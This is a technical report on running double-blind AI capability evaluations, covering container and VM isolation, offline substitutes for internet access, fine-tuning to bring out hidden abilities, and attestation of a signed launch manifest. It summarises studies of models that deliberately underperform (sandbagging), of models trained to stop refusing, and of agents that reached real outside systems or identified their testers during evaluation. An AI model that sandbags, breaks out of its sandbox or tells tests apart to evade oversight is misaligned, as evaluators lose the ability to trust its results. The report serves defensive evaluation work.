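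### Keeping the tasks apart

Tasks that share a machine usually each run in their own container, a group of processes with separate files but a shared kernel. AISI warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container. If it then breaks out through a kernel flaw, it can read the files of every other task in the tool VM.

Encrypting the VM's memory doesn't isolate the containers from each other, because they share the VM. Microsoft's Kubernetes service has a feature called Pod Sandboxing that gives groups of containers their own small VMs, but Microsoft rules it out on the service's confidential machines.

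AISI uses full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Doing this inside a confidential VM requires nested virtualisation, in which one VM runs others. Even without encryption, Google Cloud warns that nesting causes a slowdown of 10% or more, and supports it on only one of its AMD machine families.

Memory encryption makes it harder to run one VM inside another. The outer VM can't execute the instruction that starts an inner VM, so the host's hypervisor has to execute it. The hypervisor needs a block of settings for the inner VM, but can't read it because it is in encrypted memory. Hecate and OpenHCL, two earlier systems for AMD processors, avoid this problem by using VMPLs, the privilege levels inside a confidential VM, but this limits them to one inner VM.

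Takiguchi and Kourai (2026), in *Nested SEV*, built a prototype that runs several. It has two modes:

| Mode | Memory key | Can the outer VM's hypervisor read the inner VMs? |
|---|---|---|
| SEV virtualisation | A separate one for each inner VM | No |
| SEV passthrough | Shared with the outer VM | Yes |

Passthrough would suit a tool compartment, where both parties trust the launcher. The prototype's average slowdown ranged from 0.9% to 30% across configurations. Compiling the Linux kernel, which resembles an agent's programming work, took 5.8% to 22% longer than in a single confidential VM when both hypervisors were KVM, the standard one in Linux.

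The prototype isn't ready for the institute to use. The cloud provider would have to install a modified hypervisor, and Takiguchi and Kourai leave Intel TDX to future work. They also assume that an inner VM doesn't cooperate with the host. If the two did cooperate in passthrough mode, they could read all of the outer VM's memory, including the memory used by other tasks. The institute can't rule out such cooperation, because the owner might control the agent's commands and have an accomplice at the host.

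A simpler alternative is to run many small confidential VMs side by side. Microsoft's *ECas_cc_v5 and ECads_cc_v5-series (Preview)* describes a parent VM that assigns some of its resources to child VMs, each with AMD's encryption. The parent works much like an ordinary Azure VM, so the parties shouldn't give it any secrets. The feature is in preview and normally works only through Microsoft's Kubernetes service.

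For most tasks, the institute can use containers in one tool VM. It should run each of its most sensitive tasks alone in the VM.

Every attempt at a task must start from the same clean state, or files left by one attempt could help the next. Inspect creates a new sandbox for each attempt and deletes it afterwards, but an interruption can leave sandboxes behind. The launcher should therefore shut down the tool VM after each group of tasks and start the next group from the original read-only image.

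### Replacing the internet

If an evaluator lets agents use even a few approved websites, such as a public index of software packages, the agents' requests can leak secrets. Choosing one package from an index of 500,000 conveys about 19 bits, so about 270 requests could reveal a whole 300-token prompt to anyone who can read the index's logs.

An open connection also puts other people's systems at risk. The Indian Express reported that agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached real outside systems in 2026. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI promised to tighten controls on internet access, require staff to justify that access, add real-time monitoring and review how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluations.

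Real-time monitoring is difficult in a double-blind test because nobody outside the enclave may read the transcripts. A program in the harness could stop a suspicious task, but it might miss one. Removing the network is more dependable, and the evaluator can replace much of what an agent would look for online:

| What the agent needs | Offline substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | A local mirror, which is a copy of part of the package index | Unusual packages are missing |
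| Manuals and articles | Recorded websites | Links to unrecorded pages fail |
| A search engine | A search index of the recorded pages | Fewer and older results |
| Email, shops and code-hosting sites | Simulated services with invented accounts | Simpler than the real services |
| Computers to attack in a cyber test | Extra containers on a closed internal network | No real users or defenders |

The mirror must include every dependency of the chosen packages. The tool compartment also needs its own name server to direct the usual web addresses to the local copies, and a certificate that the containers accept. Without these, ordinary installation commands fail and the agent wastes time on connection errors.

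The evaluator can decide what to copy by running similar practice tasks online with a public model and recording every request. It shouldn't use the secret tasks for this, because the requests could reveal what those tasks are about. The mirror and the recorded pages should be read-only, and each task needs its own copy of any simulated service, so that an agent in one task can't leave messages for an agent in another.

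Inspect can also run on a machine without internet access. One setting makes it check that the required container images are present before any task begins. Some installations need Inspect's helper programs downloaded in advance.

Offline environments can still contain clues about who built them. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which a sandboxed agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures. Such clues matter more in a double-blind test because the harness sends whatever the agent reads to the owner's code. The institute should remove staff names, internal addresses and old log files from its image. This might also make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

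### What an offline test can miss

Some tasks work almost as well without the internet. An agent can fix a program, analyse supplied data or attack a practice network if the tool compartment contains everything the task needs. Results are less certain for tasks that depend on rare software or specialist literature, since the agent may fail only because the evaluator didn't copy the right file.

Other tasks lose much of their meaning:

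- Research on current events depends on pages that didn't exist when the evaluator made its recording.
- A test of whether a model can rent servers and copy itself to them depends on how real companies check their customers.
- A test of manipulation needs people, and simulated people may be easier or harder to fool.

In the institute's case, an offline test could show whether an agent can use laboratory software, but not how well it would gather scattered information from the live web. The institute should treat a low score on that test as weak evidence that the model is safe.

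The evaluator can estimate the loss before the secret test. It runs the same practice tasks twice with a public model, once with a controlled internet connection and once with the offline substitutes. Suppose that, out of n tasks, the model solves b only when online and c only when offline. Then

loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 100 tasks, b = 12 and c = 4, the loss is 8 percentage points and the standard error is 3.9 points. The 95% range runs from about 0 to 16 points, which is too wide to be of much use. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 4 to 12 points.

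Part of the difference may not be a real loss, because an online agent might find a published solution to a practice task. The evaluator should check the online transcripts for such solutions. The estimate also comes from a different model, and a stronger model might depend less on the web or make better use of it.

During the secret test, the harness can count how many tasks failed after the agent requested a missing package or page. If only 3 of 100 did, the missing material probably had little effect. The count misses agents that noticed there was no network and never made a request. The summary can include the count as one rounded number if the parties agree in advance.

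### Sizing 100 parallel tasks

Suppose the institute wants to run 100 agent tasks at once. In each task, the model makes 100 calls, writing 400 tokens and receiving 600 new ones each time. These are planning assumptions, and a real task could need far more or far less.

| Resource | One task | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual processor cores | 1 | 100 |
| Working memory | 4 GB | 400 GB |
| Space for new files, held in memory | 4 GB | 400 GB |
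| Shared image, package mirror and recorded sites | One read-only copy | 250 GB of encrypted disk |
| Model calls | 100 | 10,000 |
| New tokens sent to the model | 60,000 | 6 million |
| Tokens written by the model | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Key-value cache on the GPUs at the end | 30 GB | 3 TB |

As in the serving compartment, new files stay in encrypted memory. Microsoft uses the same arrangement in its confidential containers and warns that log files can fill the memory and crash the containers. Each task therefore needs a firm limit on the total size of its files.

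The 100 tasks need 800 GB, or 745 GiB, of memory in total. According to Microsoft, its largest confidential VMs with fourth-generation AMD processors have 96 virtual cores and 672 GiB. The institute would need two of those, or one of the newer machines with 160 cores and 1,020 GiB, which are still in a restricted preview.

GPU memory is a tighter limit. By its last call, a task has built up 100,000 tokens, and its key-value cache takes 30 GB at the 300 KB per token assumed earlier. The eight B200s have 464 GB left after loading the weights. If the institute staggers the starts so that tasks are at different stages, the average cache is 15 GB and about 30 tasks fit at once. Running all 100 together would take four GPU servers, each with its own copy of the model.

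The harness could instead delete old tool output to keep each task below 15,000 tokens, so that all 100 fit on one server. But the agent might lose important information. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so tight limits can make a model look weaker than it is. The institute should try a few practice tasks with longer histories and more calls before it sets these limits.

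The serving compartment should keep each task's cache until the task ends, instead of deleting it after each reply, so that the harness only has to send new tokens. Reprocessing the whole history at every call would raise the total processed from 10 million tokens to about 500 million.

Agent tasks also need faster replies. The test harness can wait 12 minutes for each batch when it runs a list of questions, but an agent needs each reply before it can make the next call. At 12 minutes a call, a task with 100 calls would take 20 hours. The parties could release replies every 30 seconds and allow another 30 seconds for the tools, so each task would take 100 minutes. If a new task starts every 200 seconds, about 30 run at once and the last one finishes after roughly seven hours.

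That schedule has about 860 release times, compared with 17 for the question list. If each one leaks one bit, the possible timing leak rises to about 860 bits, which is still less than the size of one compressed prompt. The guard also needs a longer request format, because the original holds only 512 tokens and a request can now include 600 new ones.

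## Fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's data

A low score on a question list or an agent task may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the prompts failed to bring it out. Evaluators investigate by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning is harder to arrange in a double-blind test than asking questions, because it combines the evaluator's examples with the owner's weights, and the tuned weights contain secrets of both parties.

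### What a little training brings out

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning could recover deliberately hidden abilities. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned them without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model little. Demonstrations that were often wrong limited the score, no matter how many the researchers used.

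A developer may also try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using methods meant to erase hazardous biology knowledge. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes the model's weights or activations. The table gives the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

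| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erased with representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erased with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Erased with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked. Fine-tuning on 128 examples or fewer, in at most 16 training steps, undid every method that left the model usable. Fine-tuning did not undo TAR, but TAR had damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from AISI on 60. These results come from one small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a large one.

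*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the most realistic test, a game that AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using prompts, transcripts and probes, and classified one of the five correctly. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

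That is a poor result for detection, but training did bring out the hidden abilities. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of one sandbagger, Cedar. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the other, Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password had raised it by only 13 points. An honest model also gained 10 points on a science test. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, because the training may have taught it something or shown it what kind of answer the test required.

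It also mattered which test the demonstration came from. Training Cedar on one task raised its scores on most others, but this didn't work for Oak, which sandbagged selectively. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from one subset of problems could bring out the hidden ability on the rest, so how far the effect spreads seems to depend on how the model hides the ability. Public biology questions might therefore not be enough, and the institute may have to train on questions much like its secret ones.

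Newer work supports training on examples over the alternatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), some locked models resisted reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, but training on correct examples quickly recovered the ability.

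Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recover hidden performance without training. They set the model's activations along one direction close to the value they have when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models and leaves no tuned weights to delete. However, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that such grafts need access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access can usually fine-tune instead. This objection is weaker in a double-blind test, where the serving compartment could apply the graft without showing the harness any activations. A bigger difficulty is that the right direction depends on how the model learned to sandbag, which the institute wouldn't know.

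Nearly all these experiments use models that researchers deliberately locked. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than one that hides an ability without researchers having made it do so.

### When the aim is to add ability

An evaluator can also fine-tune a model to estimate what an attacker could build from it. OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to improve it at biology with a web browser and at hacking exercises in a terminal. The tuned model did one point better than the company's o3 model on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b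 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that the tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI was judging its own model, and a double-blind test would let an outsider repeat the exercise on a model whose weights stay secret.

Unless it sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights, a company can fairly discount abilities that the training adds, because its customers get only the original model. It has much less reason to discount abilities the model already had, because a user may one day find a prompt that brings them out. Che and colleagues recommend fine-tuning partly for this reason, as a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve.

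### What training mixes together

A training example consists of a prompt and the answer the model should have given. The trainer measures how unlikely the model finds the n tokens of that answer:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

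new weights = old weights − η · gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most trainers also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser state, to smooth the steps.

The fine-tuning examples are the evaluator's secret. The gradients, optimiser state and tuned weights belong to the owner, because they could help someone reconstruct the model. They also depend on the examples, so the owner's staff must not see them either. They can therefore exist only inside the serving compartment. The parties can arrange the training in three main ways.

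### The owner's trainer inside the serving compartment

In the simplest design, the harness sends its examples through the guard to the owner's training program, which runs next to the weights. The guard needs one more message format, with fields for a prompt and an answer but none for free text. Five hundred examples of 2,300 tokens each come to under 5 MB. The training program replies with a status code and perhaps a rounded loss.

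For fine-tuning, the evaluator has to accept more code it hasn't read. Inference kernels only run the model forwards, while training also needs code for the backward pass through every layer. That code can be as secret as the kernels, and the serving compartment must confine it in the same way.

The evaluator also can't see whether the trainer did its job. A dishonest owner could set the learning rate close to zero and report success. The institute can test for this with a lock of its own:

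1. The harness has the trainer teach the model to fail at ordinary undergraduate biology unless a password appears in the prompt.
2. It fine-tunes the locked model on a few correct answers, without the password.
3. If the score doesn't recover, a low score on the secret test after tuning is no evidence that the model is safe.

The practice subject should resemble the secret one, because the trainer reads the examples and could behave well only when they are harmless. Even a close match leaves some doubt about how the trainer will behave on the secret subject.

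### A training recipe in a restricted language

Some evaluators want to keep their training method secret as well as their data. For example, they may mix several sets of examples in a particular order, or reward the model for each step of an agent task. The owner can't give a secret training program access to its weights, because the program could copy them into the tuned model's answers.

The evaluator can instead write a recipe in a small language that both parties have agreed on. A recipe might specify three passes of training on set A at learning-rate setting 2, followed by a step in which the model answers set B and the trainer reinforces the answers that the harness scores highly. An interpreter that both parties have reviewed reads the recipe and calls the owner's trainer for each step. The language has no command for reading weights or gradients, and every loop has a fixed limit.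 For reinforcement learning, the harness returns a one-byte score for each answer, so 10,000 answers need only 10 KB of scores.

Evaluators should choose the loss function from a short list. Charnock and colleagues count a free choice of loss as white-box access, and an evaluator with that freedom could, for example, reward the model for writing out numbers from its own layers.

The owner's staff never see the recipe, but the owner's code runs each step and so has enough information to reconstruct most of the method. The design is worth the extra review mainly for reinforcement learning, because a few numbered settings serve the same purpose when training on plain examples.

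### Training an adapter and leaving the weights alone

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with h rows and h columns, the model uses

W + B · A

where B has h rows and r columns, A has r rows and h columns, and the rank r is small. In the example, h is 16,384, so W has about 268 million entries. With r = 8, A and B together have about 262,000. If the whole trillion-parameter model consisted of such matrices, there would be about 3,700 of them, and the adapter would have roughly 1 billion parameters.

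Whether the institute can fine-tune the model depends on the saving in memory. A common training method uses 16 bytes of memory per trained parameter: 2 for a working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages.

| | All weights | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| Training state | 16 TB | 16 GB |
| Frozen weights | None | 1 TB |
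| B200s needed, before working memory | 88 | 6 |

Full training would take eleven eight-GPU servers, and confidential mode makes moving data between them slow. Training the adapter fits on the one server the institute already needs, with about 448 GB of memory to spare. Some of that must hold the activations for the backward pass. If the model has 100 layers and the trainer stores only the vectors between layers and recomputes the rest, an example of 2,300 tokens takes about 7.5 GB and a batch of 16 takes 120 GB.

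Ten passes over 500 such examples come to 11.5 million tokens, fewer than the 20 million the model writes in the main test. Training also processes all the tokens in an example at once, whereas the model writes its replies one token at a time. Training should therefore take less time than the test that follows, if the owner's training code is reasonably fast.

An adapter may be slightly weaker than full fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning did best on different models, and their figure of 64 out of 65 counts the better of the two for each model. Full fine-tuning might therefore still bring something out when an adapter doesn't. The institute can reduce this doubt, but not remove it, by trying two or three ranks and learning rates.

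The designs fit together, because a recipe can control an adapter's training just as well as full training. This is how they compare:

| Design | Who handles the evaluator's material | What the evaluator's side sees | What the system must delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's trainer, all weights | The trainer, which the evaluator hasn't read | Status codes, rounded losses and the tuned model's answers | Examples, gradients, optimiser state, saved copies and the whole tuned model |
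| Recipe in a restricted language | The trainer, plus an interpreter that both parties have read | The same | The same, plus the recipe, the scores and the interpreter's log |
| Adapter | The trainer | The same | Examples, gradients, optimiser state and every copy of the adapter |

### The tuned weights contain the examples

Training can make a model memorise its examples, especially when the trainer repeats a few of them many times. Taylor and colleagues' method did this with a single transcript. The adapter in the example has ample room to memorise its training data, since it holds 16 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter and the text of 500 examples comes to about 20 million bits.

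An owner that obtained the adapter could load it, type the start of a likely question and let the model complete it. Merging the adapter into the main weights wouldn't hide anything, because the owner has the original weights and could subtract them. The evaluator must not have the adapter either, because the adapter's dimensions alone reveal the model's hidden width and the number of adapted matrices, and its contents derive from the model's gradients.

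RUSI lists "access persistence" among seven security risks of outside testing and recommends time limits on access and keeping data to a minimum. A tuned model kept after the session poses this risk to both parties. Training software normally saves checkpoints periodically, and the blue team's method needs them because it picks the training pass with the best test score. All checkpoints should stay in the serving VM's encrypted memory, so that they are erased when the loader shuts down the VM and resets the GPUs. If the institute wants the same adapter later, it should keep its examples and settings and train again, because a stored adapter would need a new arrangement for its keys and could be stolen.

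Tuning also makes restarting the serving process after each batch a weaker defence, because the loader has to restore the adapter each time, and the adapter contains the training examples. A covert channel of 1 bit per second could then leak about 10,000 bits of them over the three-hour run, compared with the 600 bits possible in one batch. The loader should at least make the adapter read-only once training ends, so that the serving code can't add later prompts to it.

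For the same reason, the institute should write separate training questions that resemble the secret ones but omit their most dangerous details. It needs separate questions anyway, because testing the model on its training examples would measure only memorization. It should use a third set of questions to choose the best training pass, because picking the highest of many scores on the final test would exaggerate the gain.

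Leaked examples could do more than spoil a test. Charnock and colleagues warn that custom datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards could help someone misuse a model. The evaluator should protect its training set as carefully as its prompts.

### What chosen examples and loss curves reveal about the model

Fine-tuning puts the owner at risk because the evaluator could choose training examples that extract information about the model instead of testing it. Before fine-tuning, a model may refuse to recite its hidden instructions or passages from its training data, but training it on a few examples of compliance could remove that refusal. The recited text would reach the harness, though the final summary could carry only a few bits of it out.

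Loss values are a less obvious leak. If the answer in an example is a single token, its loss is exactly the negative log-probability of that token. A harness that received precise losses could therefore look up any token it liked and get around the fixed list that limits the extraction of the last layer. Losses also reveal something about the gradients. After one small training step on example a, the loss on example b changes by about

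−η · (gradient of a · gradient of b)

The product in brackets multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Each precise loss gives the harness one such number about the model's internals, for a pair of examples the harness chose.

The evaluator still needs some sign of progress. If the loss on the training examples never falls, the training failed. If it falls while the loss on similar questions rises, the model is memorising the examples. The reviewed link program in the serving compartment can provide this safely if it follows a few rules:

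- It reports an average over at least 100 examples, with long answers, once per pass.
- It rounds the average to a tenth, between 0 and 10.
- It sends the number only to the harness. The evaluator's staff learn whether the loss fell, and the owner learns only whether the run finished.

Ten such values carry at most 67 bits, compared with 32,000 bits for a loss curve of 1,000 steps at 32 bits each. The owner doesn't receive the curve because the loss indicates how familiar the examples are to the model, which could help identify their source. The owner's trainer could also encode part of a prompt in the values.

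The averages come from the owner's code, so they might be invented. The institute should trust the tuned model's answers more than the curve.

Queries to each tuned version should count against the original model's query budget, as they do for a minor update. The launch manifest should also limit the number of training runs, perhaps to five per model, and the number of examples in each run.

The institute can save much of this effort by testing the untuned model first. If that model already gives real help with a biological weapon, fine-tuning is unnecessary. If it scores low, the institute should train one adapter on a few hundred separate examples and run the test again. It should do this even if the company says it kept dangerous material out of the training data, because AISI reported in October 2026 that such filtering worked for open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning might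 undo it.

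## Attesting both compartments and agreeing the launch

Message formats, query budgets and limits on training runs protect the parties only if the machines start with the software and settings that both parties approved. So each party has to check the running system against the launch manifest before releasing the keys to its secrets.

### Who checks what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a shared vocabulary for attestation. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides attestation into roles, and one organisation or machine can hold several of them.

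| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own software | The guard's VM and each compartment's VM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The processor and GPU manufacturers |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Both parties, through the launch manifest |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | Each party's checking program |
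| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's verdict | Each party's key service |

Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed verdict and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The verifier and the relying party can also share a machine. The institute and the company should each run a verifier on the same machine as their key service, so that neither has to accept a verdict from the other or from the cloud provider.

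The serving VM collects a report from each of its eight GPUs and sends them on with its own. The institute relies on the loader, whose code it has read, to attest to the owner's secret code, because the hardware doesn't do so directly.

The term "mutual attestation" has two meanings. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), it means that a model provider and a user both check the same enclave, the provider before releasing the key to its weights and the user before sending data. In Imamura's *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), it means that programs in different enclaves check each other. A double-blind evaluation needs both, because the compartments also have to verify that they are connected to the agreed guard.

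In any two-way check, one side has to show its evidence first. Birkholz and colleagues note that this evidence must be safe to share with a party not yet verified. This is easy here because the reports contain only hashes, version numbers and public keys.

### Tying a connection to an attested program

A valid report proves that the agreed program is running somewhere, but not that it is at the other end of the connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes relay attacks, in which a compromised machine presents another machine's properties as its own. A company deceived this way would send the attacker the key to its weights.

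That paper's remedy, RA-TLS, builds on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *PRA-TLS* (2026) explains that the enclave's report goes into an extra field of the certificate that a server presents when a connection begins. The client checks the report while the two sides agree on session keys. The report is tied to the certificate's public key, so an attacker who copies the certificate can't complete the connection without the matching private key.

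This protection fails if the private key leaks. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of tying evidence to a TLS connection during the handshake, the exchange that sets it up. Using a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, they found that all seven were open to relaying. The published flaw, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, involves an attacker who has extracted an enclave's temporary TLS key.

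The analysis is an individual draft without IETF endorsement, and its first author is also developing a competing method. However, two makers of affected software, Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems, published security advisories, and one criticised proposal was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. *TEE Anchor* (2026) is less critical and treats designs that put the server's certificate into the attestation report as robust, but it also expects attestation after the handshake to prevent relaying. The parties should therefore attest after the handshake.

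Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, describe a way to exchange evidence over a connection that already exists. According to slides from the IETF (2026), the enclave computes

E = TLS-Exporter(label, random number, length)

report data = H(public key, E)

The exporter is a TLS function that derives a value from the connection's secret keys, so both ends get the same E. An attacker relaying messages has one connection to the company and another to the real enclave. These have different secrets, so the enclave's report doesn't match the company's connection. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* still listed these methods as drafts in September 2026.

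Google's Oak Session library also ties the report to the finished handshake, by signing a value derived from the handshake. *Don't Trust, Verify* (Gonzalez and Kolga, 2025) puts the library's encrypted-channel code at about 2,500 lines, compared with 1.2 million for BoringSSL, a common TLS library. A library that small would suit the guard, since both parties have to review all of the guard's code.

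Even then, the report might come from the wrong machine, such as one with a genuine processor in an attacker's laboratory. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that trust only particular devices, and *TEE Anchor* proposes proof of which organisation holds the machine. The parties can list the chips' identity numbers in the manifest, but they need a reliable way to learn them. Staff from both sides could watch the provider read the numbers from the rented servers.

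### Why two programs cannot contain each other's hash

The obvious way for two programs to recognise each other is to write each one's measurement into the other. *MAGE* (2020) explains why this fails. Suppose program A has measurement a and program B has measurement b. Then

a = H(code of A, b)

b = H(code of B, a)

Writing b into A changes a. The new a has to go into B, which changes b, and so on without end. With a 256-bit hash, finding a matching pair by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

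*MAGE* avoids the circular dependency by hashing in two stages. As *Cerisier* (2026) describes it, each program first gets a preliminary hash of its code alone. Every program then carries the same table of these preliminary hashes after its code. To calculate program B's full measurement, program A combines B's preliminary hash with a hash of the table. Imamura classes such methods as dependent on how one kind of hardware calculates measurements.

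Imamura's own solution works on any hardware. Each program contains a compact description from which it can reconstruct the source code of all the programs. It then builds the other program and computes that program's measurement itself. In a test with two small enclaves on Amazon's cloud, this took just under seven seconds. Because every program must contain the others' source, this could work for the guard and the loaders but not for the owner's secret code. With Imamura's current tools, a change to one program also changes the measurements of all the others.

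The launch manifest is simpler because it keeps the hashes out of the programs altogether:

1. Each party creates a signing key, and both public keys go into the guard and the loaders.
2. The parties finish these programs and measure them. The public keys don't depend on the measurements, so there is no circle.
3. The parties write all the measurements into the manifest, and both sign it.
4. Each program reads the manifest when it starts and rejects it unless both signatures are valid.

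Imamura objects to schemes like this because a program cannot check on its own whether values supplied from outside are correct. That matters when a stranger supplies them, but here a manifest needs both parties' signatures, so an honest party can block a false one by refusing to sign. The measured programs must include the public keys, because otherwise an attacker could substitute its own keys and sign any manifest it liked.

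### What the manifest contains

| Field | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Number and expiry | Manifest 12, valid for one run in the next 48 hours |
| Reviewed software | Measurements of the guard, both loaders with their operating systems, and the launcher for the tool VM |
| Secret payloads | Salted hashes of the owner's code and weights, and of the evaluator's harness, prompts and tool image |
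| Firmware floors | The oldest acceptable firmware version for each processor |
| GPU evidence | Eight B200s in confidential mode, with accepted driver and firmware versions and debugging off |
| Machines | Chip identity numbers, and every VM allowed on each server |
| Connections | Serving compartment to guard, guard to evaluation compartment, evaluation compartment to tool VM |
| Messages | Formats, output types, sampling settings and release times |
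| Budgets | Tokens, probe directions, restarts and training runs, with the totals already used |
| Summary | Ten whole percentages, and who receives them |
| Signatures | One from each party |

The reviewed software must match exact hashes, but the firmware only has to meet a minimum version, because the cloud provider updates it on its own schedule and newer versions usually fix flaws. According to Trask and colleagues, the firmware version affects the key that signs the report, so a machine with older firmware can't produce a valid report for a newer version. Neither party can rebuild this firmware from source, so both have to trust the manufacturer.

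The hashes of secret files need a salt for the same reason as the hashes in the guard's log. The salt travels with the encrypted files, and only the loader decrypts it.

The expiry date stops anyone from reusing an old manifest after the parties find a flaw in the software it lists. The host may be able to set a VM's clock back, so the parties' key services should check the date against their own clocks.

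### What a hash of secret code proves

A hash is strong evidence when both parties have read the code. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, so one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

The institute can't rebuild the owner's kernels because it doesn't have the source, but the hash in the manifest is still useful in two ways. If the hash is the same in March and June, the code is too, so any change in the scores must have another cause. The hash also commits the owner to one version. If the institute later suspects a leak, an expert whom both parties accept can inspect the code, and the owner can't hand over an altered copy because its hash wouldn't match.

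Later inspection is possible only if the code still exists. An owner could claim to have deleted it, so the contract should require the owner to keep each version for a fixed time, perhaps two years, and should treat a missing copy as a breach.

The hash still doesn't show whether the code behaves well, and malicious code could behave normally until it received a particular prompt. The same limit applies to reviewed programs. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that if an approved application has a function for exporting weights, attestation doesn't remove it.

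The reviewed sandbox around the secret code therefore matters more than the code's hash. Gonzalez and Kolga apply this principle in Oak Functions, Google's open-source sandbox for private code. It stops the code inside from writing logs, saving files outside the enclave or opening network connections, so users have to verify the sandbox but not the code. If the loader's sandbox and the guard work, they limit what hostile code can leak to the same extent whatever its hash. The institute needs the payload hash mainly to compare runs and settle disputes.

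### A launch from start to finish

1. Both parties build the guard, the loaders and their operating systems from the same source. They compare the hashes and resolve any difference.
2. Each party salts and hashes its secret files and sends the other party only the hashes. It encrypts the files and uploads them to the host's storage.
3. The parties fill in the manifest, and each signs it on its own computer.
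4. The host starts the VMs. The guard and the loaders read the manifest, check both signatures and create temporary keys.
5. Each party connects to every VM and sends a fresh random number. The VM returns a signed report tied to that number, the connection, the VM's public key and the manifest's hash. The serving VM adds the GPU reports.
6. Each party's verifier compares the reports with the manifest. If everything matches, it signs a pass that lists the VMs' public keys.
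7. The guard connects only to VMs whose keys appear on both passes. The VMs check the guard's key in the same way.
8. The company's key service encrypts the key to its weights and code so that only the serving loader can read it. The institute's key service does the same for the evaluation loader. Each acts only on its own verifier's result.
9. The loaders decrypt the files, compare their hashes with the manifest, start the programs and close the connections they used for loading. Once both report success, the guard passes the first prompt.

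The passes follow the passport model and help keep the guard small. If the guard checked hardware reports itself, it would need code to read several manufacturers' formats, and the code for each format could contain a bug. With passes, it only verifies two signatures. An honest party is safe even if the other signs a false pass, because the guard requires both passes.

Neither party gains much by making the other release its key first. If the institute withdraws after the company has released its key, the weights stay in a sealed VM that never receives a prompt, and if the company withdraws after the institute has released its key, the prompts stay in the evaluation compartment.

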